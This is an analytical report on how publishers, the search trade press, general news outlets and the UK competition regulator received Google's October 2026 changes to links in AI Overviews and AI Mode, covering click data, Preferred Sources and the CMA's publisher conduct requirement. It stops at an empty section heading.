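# How publishers and the search industry received Google's October 2026 changes to links in AI search

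## What Google changed in October 2026

Google Search still lists web pages, as it has since the 1990s, but it often shows a short AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above or among them. A second product, AI Mode, replaces the list with a conversation in which Google answers at length and the user can ask follow-up questions. Users can also continue from an AI Overview into AI Mode, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. In October 2026, AI Mode still accounted for only 6.8% of searches in data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, according to Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

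On 15 October 2026, Google announced that both products would show links to websites more often and more prominently. Website owners care about whether more prominent links bring them more readers.

### Links in an AI answer

An ordinary search result shows a page's title, its address and a line or two of text. Sometimes that text is enough, but readers usually have to open the page to find what they need. An AI answer appears on the screen with its links, so a reader who only wanted a fact can stop there. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, a guide from early 2025, describes the links in AI Overviews as leading to web content that supports the information in the summary, for people who want to dig deeper.

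AI answers usually have fewer links than web search results, too. GBH (2026), the Boston public broadcaster, contrasted the handful of links in a chatbot's summary with the pages of links a web search returns. In November 2026 Google published a document on how it chooses links for AI answers, *Attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features*. Barry Schwartz, editor of the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, covered it in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026) and called it "chock-full" of information on how Google picks them.

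Publishers care about this because most of them earn their money from visitors, who see advertisements and sometimes buy subscriptions. Visits that come through a link on another site are called referral traffic, and Google is a very large source of it. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) says that the company's products send billions of clicks a day to the web and drive revenue for websites. Google also pays some publishers for content under commercial agreements, but a reader who gets the answer on Google's page and leaves sees none of the publisher's advertisements.

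Three measures come up constantly in the argument over AI search. Impressions are the number of times a link is shown to users, clicks are the number of times users follow it, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. Suppose Google shows a newspaper's link 1,000 times in a week and readers click it 20 times, a click-through rate of 2%. Google then makes links more common and shows the newspaper's link 2,000 times the next week. If readers click 30 times, the rate falls to 1.5% even though the newspaper gains ten visits. If they click 20 times, the rate falls to 1% and the number of visits stays the same. A rise in impressions or a fall in the click-through rate therefore doesn't show whether the newspaper gained or lost readers.

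### The five changes

Hema Budaraju, a vice president of product management at Google, announced the changes in a post on the company's blog, Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*. There were five, and they were at different stages. Digital Matters' *More Links in AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) sorted them by Google's own wording on status, and the Japanese technology site Jetstream went through which product each one affects, in 石井 (2026), in *Google「AI による概要/AI モード」情報源WEBページにアクセスしやすく*. Put together, the two accounts give this picture:

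| Change | AI Overviews | AI Mode | Status on 15 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More inline links, higher in the answer | Yes | Yes | Launching |
| Section at the top for one or two official pages | Accounts differ | Yes | Test |
| News carousels in more countries and languages | Yes | Yes | Expansion of an existing feature |
| Thumbnails on related articles at the end of an answer | Yes | Yes | Launching, with no test label |
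| Clickable creator and publisher names on video results | No | Yes | Test, begun that week |

**Inline links** sit inside the text of the answer, on or beside the words they support. Google said it had already made "continued and substantial increases" in their number, which is consistent with its December 2025 announcement of more inline links in AI Mode. The new change was that they would appear "higher up in responses more frequently" (quoted in Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*), presumably because people read from the top and many stop early.

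Google gave no figures for either statement, so anyone who wants to check them has to look at the search page. One such check found evidence against Google's statements. David Konitzny of Peec AI, a company that tracks AI search, recorded where the first inline link appears in AI Overviews. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* that this link was in the first third of the answer 76.8% of the time on 21 September and 51.8% of the time on 20 November. Konitzny saw two distinct drops, one around 9 October, shortly before the announcement, and one around 30 October, two weeks after it.

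These figures cover only AI Overviews, and links in AI Mode may have moved differently. They also measure position as a share of the answer's length, so if Google shortened its summaries, the first link could fall outside the first third while staying on the same line. The figures don't count links either, so the number may well have risen. Still, a fall of 25 percentage points is hard to reconcile with a promise of higher placement, and Google has published no measurement of its own to compare.

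Google is testing a separate section at the top of the answer for searches where the user needs a particular official page, such as an airline's refund page. The section has one or two links and a short explanation of why each is useful. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* that Google presented the test as an extension of how it already handles searches for a particular website.

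Accounts differ on where the section appears. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, placed it at the top of an AI Mode response, while 石井 placed it in both products. Google's phrase, "Search AI experiences", could mean either, but its airline example is an AI Mode answer, so AI Mode is the safe reading. The question hardly matters for news publishers, because the section favours sites where a person can complete a task, such as those of companies, public offices and associations. A newspaper's site is rarely the only place to complete one.

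**News carousels** are the change with the most obvious bearing on news sites. When a user asks about a developing story, Google may give a little context and then a row of recent articles. Google announced the format in May 2026. It reached AI Overviews in June and AI Mode in August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026). In October Google extended it to "additional locations and languages globally" without naming any, so a publisher in Portugal, for example, could not tell from the announcement whether anything had changed for its readers.

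**Related articles.** Some AI answers end with a list of further reading under the heading "Dive Deeper". Google has added thumbnail images to these links and given them what it calls a "more clickable design". The list is still below the answer, so only readers who get that far will see it.

Google began testing clickable creator and publisher names in AI Mode's video results. Clicking a name opens a Search profile, a Google page that gathers the work of that creator or publisher, so the first click keeps the user on Google.

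Two of the changes were tests, and Google did not say which countries they covered or when they would end. Another extended an existing feature to places Google did not name. Website owners could expect to see only the inline links and the thumbnails in ordinary use, and Google did not say how many answers these would affect.

### Preferred Sources

The announcement's only growth figure was for Preferred Sources, a setting that lets readers pick sites they want to see more of. Google introduced it in 2025 for Top Stories, the block of news articles among ordinary search results. Readers open the source preferences in Google's settings, search for a site and tick a box. Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* reported that over half of early testers chose four or more sites.

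Google brought the setting to AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May 2026, announcing it in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. Choosing a site makes its articles more likely to appear in Top Stories, but in AI answers it only added a "Preferred" badge to links that Google was going to show anyway. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources* explained at the time that Google planned to use the choice in selecting links but did not do so yet. Google's guide for site owners makes the same distinction, describing articles as "more likely to appear" in Top Stories but mentioning only a badge for AI answers. The October coverage was less precise. Gangwar wrote that the carousels would prioritise a reader's chosen sites, and 石井 wrote that articles from those sites would appear more readily, whereas Google had said in May only that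 the carousels would "highlight" them.

Publishers face conditions too. A site has to publish fresh material, and readers can choose a whole domain or subdomain but not a folder within one. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May* that a media group that keeps its food pages in a folder of its main site can't offer them separately from its politics coverage. A publisher that has kept its site out of Google's AI features also gives up the badge there.

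In October Google said that the number of people using Preferred Sources had grown more than sevenfold since the start of 2026. Abu-Fadel, Digital Matters and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, all repeated the claim without a starting number, so readers can't tell from their reports how many people use the feature. Sevenfold growth could mean an increase from 100,000 people to 700,000, a negligible share of Google's users, or from ten million to 70 million, a more substantial one.

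The starting date also inflates the figure, because some of the sevenfold growth must come from Google making Preferred Sources available to more people. Stein and Zaidi had announced on 10 December 2025 that the setting would reach English-language users worldwide within days and all other supported languages early in 2026. At the start of the year, many of the people who could later use it had only just received it or did not have it yet.

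Google has published absolute numbers for a different measure, the count of sites that at least one person has chosen. That count was nearly 90,000 in December 2025, more than 345,000 in May 2026 and more than 600,000 in August, a little under seven times the December figure. It can't serve as the missing base because each site is counted only once, however many readers choose it. The total shows how widely readers' choices are spread, but not how many readers are choosing.

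The closest Google has come to giving click figures is a ratio. In December 2025 it said that people who pick a site click through to it twice as much on average, and in May 2026 that people are "twice as likely" to click through to a Preferred Source. It did not specify the comparison. If it was comparing them with other readers, much of the difference could arise because people choose sites they already like. The ratio is also weak evidence about AI answers, because Google first gave it more than five months before the badge appeared in them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*, reported that Google was still repeating both the doubling and the sevenfold growth on 1 December, when it merged Preferred Sources with the Follow button in Discover, its personalised article feed, and renamed the result Favorites.

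Google gave no click figures for the new link placements in October. It also did not explain how it would judge whether they had worked, beyond a promise, quoted by Abu-Fadel, to "keep refining these experiences based on what works best". Website owners could not get click figures from their own records, because Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, reported impressions in AI answers but not clicks. When Schwartz pressed Google on this, it replied that it would "introduce additional metrics over time". Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Merges Preferred Sources Into Favorites* that Google added clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode on 1 December, nearly seven weeks after the links began to change.

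## What the search trade press said

The trade press, the news sites that search specialists read to follow Google, complained mainly about the missing click figures. Barry Schwartz did so on the day of the announcement, in a Search Engine Roundtable article whose headline ended "Won't Show Click Data". Schwartz has reported on most of Google's changes to AI links, so he could compare this one with the others. He also has a stake in the matter, because he runs a web services firm and consults for SEO specialists, and the "we" in his sentence "We want click data" is an industry that sells clicks.

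### Schwartz's article

Schwartz wrote that Google had updated its links "for the umpteenth time". He said Google always claims to want searchers to click through to publishers, but "it feels as if" those efforts "continue to fail". Much of the article simply lists the changes, with screenshots. He wrote "I commend Google for trying", then told Google to back up its talk of encouraging clicks by adding click data to its AI performance reports.

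Google replied that it was still working with website owners to learn "what insights will be most helpful to inform their strategies", and that it would add metrics over time. Schwartz answered that the most helpful metric is clicks, which is also "the number one metric for Google Ads". Advertisers on Google Search usually pay per click, so Google already counts clicks on its results pages for them.

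Google's reply repeated, word for word, a sentence from *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, its 3 June 2026 post introducing the AI report in Search Console. That report showed impressions, the pages that appeared in AI answers and the countries where they appeared. Google did not name the next metric or give a date in either June or October. It added click data on 1 December, although Schwartz's headline had made its reply sound like a refusal.

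Schwartz could see that Google had changed the links again, that the links on creators' names led to Google pages, and that the AI report left out clicks. He couldn't tell whether the earlier changes had brought websites more visitors, because Google had not released the data he was asking for. His phrase "It feels as if" fairly reflects that uncertainty, and he cited no traffic figures. He also covered the announcement for Search Engine Land, another trade site, where, according to Digital Matters, he doubted that searchers who get a full answer will click through. He was reasoning about how searchers behave and had not measured their clicks.

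Whether the links have failed also depends on what they are compared with. Suppose 1,000 people search for something and an ordinary results page sends 400 of them to websites. An AI answer with links at the bottom sends 40, and a redesigned one with links in the text sends 60. Google could truthfully say that the redesign raised clicks by half, but publishers could still be disappointed because they would get 340 fewer visits than from the ordinary page. Schwartz didn't say which comparison he had in mind, but his doubt about searchers who already have a full answer fits the comparison with the ordinary page.

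### The earlier changes

"Umpteenth" is easier to check than "fail". Google changed the links in its AI answers at least eight times between August 2025 and August 2026:

- On 25 August 2025 Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, announced rows of link cards inside AI Mode answers on desktop and said mobile would follow. He wrote that Google's "long term north star is to show more inline links", as the trade site Search Engine Journal reported. PPC Land's *Google enhances AI Mode with embedded links to boost web exploration* quoted his only statement about the effect: people "are more likely to click" links inside an answer when they know more about where the links go. He gave no figure.
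- On 10 December 2025 Google added more inline links to AI Mode, redesigned them and began putting contextual introductions beside some links, short statements of why a page might be worth a visit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) presented this as Stein keeping his promise, and reported no measure of its effect.
- In February 2026 groups of links began to open in a pop-up when desktop users hovered over them, with site names and short descriptions. Google also made the link icons more prominent on desktop and mobile. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs* reported the change without any click figures from Google. Brodie Clark, an SEO specialist, had already caught a similar design in testing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links*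 (2025).
- By early March 2026 Google had changed AI Mode's recipe results to "better connect people with recipe creators", in the words of a Search Engine Land headline that Search Engine Roundtable (2026) listed.
- On 6 May 2026 Google announced five changes at once, which Budaraju (2026) set out in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Many answers would end with suggestions for further reading. Links from a user's news subscriptions would carry a label. Answers would preview forum and social media posts and name the creator or community. More links would sit right next to the text they support, and desktop users would see a site's name or page title when they hovered over an inline link. Google reported an effect only for the subscription labels: in early testing, people were "significantly more likely" to click links that carried one.
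- The other three changes came on 27 May 2026, with the "Preferred" badge, and in June and August, when news carousels reached AI Overviews and then AI Mode.

October was therefore at least the ninth round of changes in under fourteen months. Google had been adjusting these links since at least 2024, when it said in a post, *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*, that links placed directly within AI Overviews were "driving higher traffic to publisher sites", again without giving a number.

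Schwartz was right about how often Google makes these changes, but that doesn't mean the earlier ones failed. A company that constantly tests link designs and releases each improvement would produce a similar list. Budaraju described Google's approach in May as "testing, learning and improving". Google could publish any test results it has, but so far it has given little detail. Apart from the doubling it claims for Preferred Sources, it said in 2024, August 2025 and May 2026 that clicks had gone up, or that people were more likely to click, without saying by how much.

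The May statement about subscriptions is also hard to interpret. Google may have compared labelled links with the same links unlabelled, in which case the label made a difference. Or it may have compared them with links to other sites, and subscribers may simply prefer the papers they pay for. PPC Land (2026), a news site about search and digital advertising, took it as a comparison with unlabelled links and later in the article called the result a "statistically significant uplift". Google had written only "significantly", which in a company blog post may just mean "a lot".

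### From "glad" to "umpteenth"

Schwartz had been much warmer about the earlier rounds. In December 2025, in Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test*, he called Google's efforts to encourage clicks "welcome" and hoped they would send publishers more traffic. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026), he wrote that he had liked some of the May changes when he saw Google testing them and was "glad to see Google officially roll them out". He liked the carousels in June, and when they came to AI Mode in August he wrote in Search Engine Roundtable, "I am happy again". He acknowledged that not everyone was happy, linking to a comment by Adam of the recipe site Inspired Taste, but still thought the carousels were better than no link cards.

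Seven weeks later he was writing "umpteenth". His view had changed less than that suggests, because he was judging designs in May and August but mostly results in October. A person can like a carousel and still doubt that it brings anyone to a website. But he had no click figures to support his optimism in May either, so it was as much a hunch as his pessimism in October.

The June report in Search Console may explain the change of tone. Until then, Google gave website owners no separate figures for its AI features, so the lack of clicks was part of a general lack of data. From June, Google gave some of them impressions without clicks, and each new promise about links made the missing click data more obvious. That would fit an article in which Schwartz criticized little about the new designs but wrote a lot about the report.

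Schwartz was harsher still on 24 November, when he reported David Konitzny's finding that the first inline link in AI Overviews had moved down the answer. He called this "pretty wild to see" after so many Google executives had said how much they love links, and in his headline he described Google as "Burying" them. This time he had measurements to support his criticism, although they covered only where links appear and not how many people click them.

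### Other trade sites and practitioners

Search Engine Journal reported the October announcement more neutrally. The headline of Southern (2026), *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, presented the higher placement as a fact on the day Google promised it. Two days later the site's weekly round-up, Southern (2026), *Rank Tracker Data, ChatGPT Tags & AI Search Links*, covered the links as one item among several, alongside missing tracking tags in ChatGPT and changes at Bing.

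Search Engine Journal had argued more fully in May that putting a link next to the claim it supports may make people more inclined to click, but doesn't change how many searches end without a click because the AI answer fully satisfies the user. Schwartz raised the same doubt in October, but Search Engine Journal explained more clearly where links could help. For example, if 800 of 1,000 searchers get all they need from the answer, a better link can only attract clicks from the other 200.

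Google would presumably dispute that the 800 are out of reach. Its further-reading suggestions are for people who have their answer and might be curious about something related. Someone who asks how cities have added green space, for example, might then open an article on a restored stream in Seoul. Some people do read on, and others click to check a claim. How many do so depends on the search, and none of these articles had data on it. In May, Search Engine Land was more hopeful than Search Engine Journal. It wrote that links beside the relevant text "should encourage searchers to dig deeper", because they are close to what the searcher is reading.

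PPC Land pointed out that Google's May announcement gave a result for subscription labels but no comparable data for inline links or hover previews, so the announcement didn't establish whether publishers would get more clicks. PPC Land also saw a pattern of Google presenting changes as good for users while leaving their effect on publishers' traffic unclear.

Background figures in the same article could be cited both for and against the view that Google's efforts were failing. Ahrefs, which makes SEO software, had found a larger fall in click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews in February 2026 than in April 2025, although Google was adding links during that period. By contrast, the research firm Datos had found that the share of US searches ending without a click fell from 24.5% in December 2025 to 22.4% in March 2026. The Datos data covered only desktop searches, and neither study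 isolated the effect of a link design.

The most favourable comments came from Lily Ray, vice president of SEO and AI search at the marketing agency Amsive. When the hover pop-ups appeared in February, she wrote that she was "REALLY hoping it sticks", according to Search Engine Journal. In May she was enthusiastic about the previews of forum posts and other first-hand sources. According to PPC Land, she argued that people with real experience produce insights that language models can't come up with on their own, that searchers want those insights, and that Google was now linking straight to the pages that contain them. She concluded that first-hand experience now "can drive additional clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode".

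Ray posted this on the day of the announcement, so it was a forecast. Its weak point is the assumption that a link will lead to a click. In Google's own example, a search about photographing the northern lights, the answer might quote a photography forum on exposure time. A reader who only wanted the exposure time would have no need to open the forum. Julian Smits, commenting under Ray's post, agreed with her about first-hand material. He had noticed that ChatGPT and Perplexity tend to cite pages with personal examples and a recognisable author, but a cited page doesn't necessarily get visitors.

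The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism, took no side in October. It said publishers would have more opportunities to appear in AI answers, but Google had not shown that any of the changes would increase referral traffic. Abu-Fadel edited the article from an AI-written draft.

Fewer people were outright sceptical of the October changes than the number of sceptical articles suggests. Schwartz wrote for both Search Engine Roundtable and Search Engine Land, and Digital Matters repeated the doubts he raised in Search Engine Land. Digital Matters also drew its own careful conclusion, that more links in AI Mode are "a change in what Google shows, not proof of more clicks".

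It also told website owners to mark 15 October in their reports in the meantime, watch impressions and clicks for their most important pages, and add a button inviting readers to choose the site as a Preferred Source. The date is worth marking, but comparing the weeks before and after it can't show much, because Google was still mixing clicks from AI answers into each site's ordinary search total. If a newspaper's clicks rose in late October, the cause might have been the new links, a higher ranking in ordinary results, or a big story that week.

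## How general news outlets explained the change

General news outlets wrote less than the trade press about missing click figures and more about why Google had changed the links, because most of their readers don't run a website. Some presented the change as a convenience for people who search, and others as a response to publishers who were losing visitors. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan stated the second explanation as fact in its headline.

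### A convenience for searchers

Gangwar, writing for Android Authority, explained almost every change in terms of what users could do with it. According to the headline, Google was making it easier to find the websites "you're actually looking for". Gangwar mentioned publishers' traffic only in the last sentence, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the new links and carousels can offset the traffic many publishers have lost since AI Overviews began.

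In *Only the facts*, Diaz (2026) told Android Central readers that more prominent links let people fact-check the answer, which is a narrower reason for the change. Links can serve that purpose without a click, because the name of a well-known newspaper beside a claim may reassure a reader who never opens the article. Li, at 9to5Google, described Google as "continuing its work" on links, which explains the change without an outside cause.

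Gangwar's and Li's articles went online within a minute of Google's post, so Google had probably briefed both sites in advance. They would have had little time to ask publishers what they thought. But they didn't have to accept Google's account, since Schwartz published his complaint about click data in the same minute.

The Media Copilot's article appeared about three hours later and treated the effect on referral traffic as unknown. Abu-Fadel attributed to Google the aim of making the web "simpler, more visual, and more engaging" to explore, and didn't suggest another motive. The article's doubts about traffic are compatible with either explanation of why Google acted.

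### AFP's report

AFP, the French news agency, sells its reports to outlets around the world, which edit the text. *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026), published by Pakistan's Geo News, says Google made its announcement "as publishers warn" that AI summaries divert users from their sites. *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (2026), published by India's Deccan Chronicle, says it did so "as brands and news publishers warn of a sharp decline in their traffic". Both openings mention the warnings alongside the announcement without claiming that one led to the other.

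According to Geo News, AFP supported the warnings by citing several studies in which AI summaries reduced how often people open links, a 40% drop in news publishers' traffic from Google, and an August complaint to France's competition authority by Apig, which represents French daily newspapers. This evidence shows that publishers had a grievance, but none of it comes from inside Google.

The French site 24matins was blunter, writing in a subheading of *Google retouche sa recherche par IA pour remettre les liens en vue* (2026) that traffic was eroding and Google "corrige le tir" (roughly, "is correcting its aim"). The article doesn't credit AFP, but it includes the same 40% figure, complaint and count of two billion monthly users for AI Overviews, which Google's parent company had given more than a year earlier. 24matins also used that count to suggest another reason for the change, that the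 AI features had become too big for Google to leave their links unchanged.

### Al Bayan and InternetUA

Al Bayan published *نزيف زيارات المواقع الإخبارية يدفع جوجل للتحرك والبحث عن حلول* on 18 October 2026 under the byline "agencies". The headline translates roughly as "Haemorrhage of visits to news sites pushes Google to act and look for solutions". The opening paragraph is more careful, stating that Google announced the changes at a time when news sites face a sharp fall in visits from search engines. This is close to AFP's wording, and Al Bayan cited AFP for the point that the change followed studies of how ready-made answers affect visits.

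The 40% figure in the line under the headline comes from Chartbeat, which measures audiences for news sites. Al Bayan reported it as a 40.2% fall in referrals from Google Search between July 2025 and July 2026, after a 21.9% fall the year before. AFP's phrase "traffic from Google" was less precise, because Google also sends readers through Discover, where Chartbeat recorded a smaller fall.

To explain the losses, Al Bayan cited a study in which the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, tracked 900 American adults in March 2025. In searches that showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time and a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. In searches without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time. Al Bayan concluded that AI answers are associated with fewer visits, but that these findings alone don't prove that AI caused the whole fall.

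Al Bayan also described causes unrelated to Google's links, drawing on the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The paper reported that in 30 of 48 markets, more people get news from social and video platforms than from news sites and apps. Visits to news sites from Facebook had fallen by 43% and from X by 46% in about two and a half years. The share of people very interested in news had dropped from 59% in 2021 to under 46% in 2026 in the markets where the institute could compare the two years.

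The headline therefore goes further than this evidence. It implies that AI answers take visits away from news sites and that this loss made Google change its links. Chartbeat, Pew and the Reuters Institute measure what readers do, so their figures can help show why visits fell, but not why Google acted.

InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, had offered a similar explanation a day earlier in *Google змінить пошукову видачу з ШІ після скарг видавців на падіння трафіку* (2026). The headline translates as "Google will change AI search results after publishers' complaints about falling traffic". The text came from another Ukrainian site, kurs.com.ua, and cited Google's post, the US technology site The Verge and the Brazilian daily Folha de S.Paulo.

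InternetUA also cited Pew, but warned that data from March 2025 don't describe traffic today. It noted that Google had not forecast how many extra clicks the changes would bring. It added that Google was rearranging links and had no plans to give up AI answers.

### How widely the explanation spread

Other Arabic reports on the October change are hard to find. Five outlets, publishing in four languages including Arabic, linked the announcement to publishers' losses, but they are better counted as two lines of reporting. Geo News and Deccan Chronicle printed the same AFP report, 24matins used the same facts, and Al Bayan cited AFP. Only InternetUA named a different set of sources. Neither line of reporting included evidence from inside Google.

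News outlets had also given this explanation before October. When Google added hover pop-ups in February, ITdaily cited the complaints as background in its headline, *Google makes links more visible in AI mode following criticism from publishers*. The Verge's report on the same change, which the Jordanian site Ammon News reposted as *Google’s AI search results will make links more obvious*, described it in the context of concern over publishers' traffic and a European Commission investigation.

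In May, five months before the French phrase appeared, Ars Technica used a similar one in the title of *Course correction* (2026), and added that Google "is not admitting fault". On 3 June, the day Google introduced its AI report in Search Console, Hutchinson (2026) gave Google's motive in the title *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*.

Journalists may have repeated the explanation because it is right. Their employers also depend on visits from Google, which gives them a stake in the dispute. Geo News, Deccan Chronicle and 24matins all asked readers, through a link beside their articles, to choose them as a Preferred Source. But Gangwar's article carried a similar button and still led with convenience, so a commercial interest doesn't determine how an outlet tells the story.

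### Whether lost traffic caused the change

According to Al Bayan's headline, the loss of visits pushed Google to act, while according to InternetUA's, Google acted after complaints. These claims differ because Google could respond to complaints while believing that the people complaining are wrong about their traffic, which has been close to its public position.

In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged "some questions" about traffic to websites. She answered in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that the total number of clicks from Google's unpaid results had been "relatively stable year-over-year". News sites could still have lost heavily if other kinds of site gained. Even so, Google is unlikely to announce that it is repairing a loss after publicly describing its clicks as stable.

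The October timing is weak evidence that Apig's August complaint to the authority prompted Google's announcement. Google had changed its AI links at least nine times since 25 August 2025, or about once every seven or eight weeks, so a link change would have soon followed almost any bad news for publishers. Google had also changed its links in May and June, before Apig complained.

The 40% fall also cannot have prompted Google to start its series of link changes. Chartbeat measured the fall from July 2025 to July 2026, and Google added link cards to AI Mode only a month after that period began. The fall could have encouraged Google to continue the changes, or the smaller fall of the previous year could have prompted it to start them.

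The order of events in the summer of 2025 fits the publishers' explanation better. Pew published its findings in July, Reid answered questions about traffic on 6 August, and Google announced the link cards on 25 August. But Google had been adjusting the links in AI Overviews since 2024, and a new design usually takes longer than three weeks to build and test. The criticism may have affected when Google announced the cards or how it described them without being the reason it made them.

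The news carousels and thumbnails on related articles in the October announcement could plausibly help newspapers. The other two tests, a section for official pages and clickable creator names, would help them much less and fit a general effort to make AI answers easier to use. AFP's report in Geo News left out both of these tests, which made the package look more like an answer to publishers than it was.

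Google has explained its changes each time as a way to help users. In December 2025 Stein and Zaidi wrote that people want faster information, more context and "authentic connections with creators". In May Budaraju said AI answers are most helpful when they make it easy to "connect with authentic voices". The clicks that Google says it wants to encourage could help both users and publishers.

Google may have had other motives. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports an interview in which Reid said that people "want AI and the web". Reid also distinguished websites that AI can easily replace from those it can't. If she is right about demand, Google would have had a reason to add links even without complaints from publishers. But Reid was speaking for Google, and the article came out nearly six weeks after the announcement.

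Google also needs websites to stay in its AI answers. In June it began testing a control that lets site owners withdraw from them, and it mentioned the UK's competition authority when it did so. A site that withdraws receives no visits from AI answers, so a newspaper that gets a thousand visitors a day from them has more to lose by leaving than one that gets ten. More prominent links could therefore give publishers a reason to stay and give Google something to show regulators. This is an inference from the incentives, and Google hasn't described its motive in those terms.

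Publishers' losses probably had some influence on Google's long series of changes to links, since Google knew about their complaints and answered them in public. That is a weaker claim than Al Bayan's headline. The available evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the changes came from pressure by publishers, pressure by regulators, or an ordinary wish to improve the product.

Google's internal records could show whether it made the October changes to help publishers. The most useful would be the documents in which its staff proposed the changes and set the test for releasing them. Suppose Google had tried two designs, one that sent 30 of every 1,000 users to a website without reducing use of AI Mode, and another that sent 50 but reduced use slightly. Choosing the second would be good evidence that Google wanted to help publishers even if people used AI Mode less, while choosing the first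 would suggest that it put use of its own product ahead of publishers' traffic.

A dated list of the countries and languages that received the news carousels would be weaker evidence but easier to publish. If countries got carousels soon after their publishers complained, and similar countries without complaints got them much later, the pattern would favour the publishers' explanation. The comparison would need care, however. According to 24matins, AI Overviews and AI Mode arrived in France only at the end of July, a few weeks before Apig's complaint, so a French carousel in October could be a response to the newspapers or the next stage of a recent launch.

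## What publishers asked of Google and regulators

Few publishers seem to have commented publicly on the October links. The News/Media Alliance, which represents American news and magazine publishers, appears to have issued no statement about them. In a separate dispute with Google, the News/Media Alliance (2026) asked the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission on 7 October to investigate the company's spam policies.

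Other trade bodies had complained before the announcement. On 1 October Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, which represents online publishers in the US, responded to a court ruling by accusing Google of sending "less and less traffic and value back" to them (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*). The European Publishers Council had complained to the European Commission by May, and the UK's News Media Association had written to the British competition regulator.

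The lack of comment doesn't show whether publishers liked the new links, which they had no click data to judge. They kept pressing governments, however. On 27 October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* that the groups wanted leaders meeting in Montreal that week to commit to monitoring how AI uses news. Three days later, a coalition of French media publishers complained to the European Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Burnod (2026) in *Google AI Overview*. Both efforts were probably under way before 15 October, so they are weak evidence of what publishers thought of the links, though publishers evidently didn't see the links as a reason to drop either effort.

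Publishers mainly demanded click data, a way to leave AI answers without leaving Google Search, and payment. Google had offered something on each by October. In the UK, a regulator had also ordered it to meet the first two demands.

### The UK requirement

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, decided on 10 October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in general search. This status means that Google has substantial and entrenched market power there, and it allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. It doesn't imply that Google has broken the law. The CMA imposed its first such rule, the publisher conduct requirement, on 3 June 2026.

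The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it protects a recipe blogger as well as a national newspaper. The requirement covers only what Google shows to people in the UK. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the notice, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. The requirement runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

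Google also has to send compliance reports, backed by data, to the CMA and publish them. They are due every six months in the first year, after which the CMA will review how often it needs them. The CMA can demand further evidence if it doubts what Google reports.

Under the part of the requirement that deals with links, Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately and to give users "a clear means to access" it. Google may consider the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. The notice sets no minimum number of links, no position on the page and no target for clicks. Google could therefore meet this part of the requirement even if nobody opened a newspaper's links, as long as they were clearly labelled and easy to open.

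Google must also explain how it chooses the content it credits, how it checks that the credit is accurate and how publishers can report mistakes. Its November document on attribution and factuality appeared in the weeks before the deadline and deals with the same subjects, so the requirement probably prompted it. The October link changes may also have helped Google show compliance, but Google had started redesigning links long before June 2026, so the requirement can't be the reason for all the redesigns.

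### Click data

Google introduced impression reports in June, first for a small group of site owners in the UK. It began extending them to everyone on 31 August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026). The reports still left out clicks in October.

The CMA's notice requires "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement", which is open to interpretation. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary the CMA issued in August, is more specific, listing impressions, clicks and click-through rates, as well as referral data that would help publishers judge the quality of visits. A newspaper would want to know, for example, whether people arriving from AI answers read several articles or left after a few seconds.

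The summary describes these figures as "aggregated across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode", so Google may be able to comply by reporting combined totals. Publishers could not then tell how many of their clicks came from each product, which would make it hard to judge the October changes, some of which affected only one of the two. The CMA wrote in its reasons for the decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), that it had not so far seen "a convincing case" for more detailed metrics.

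Google first made its seemingly open-ended promise to add metrics "over time" on 3 June, the day the CMA set a UK deadline. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google still had nothing to announce on 2 November. Google released the click figures on 1 December, two days before the deadline. The timing strongly suggests that the UK rule determined when publishers got the figures, even if Google had always meant to release them.

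### Leaving AI answers

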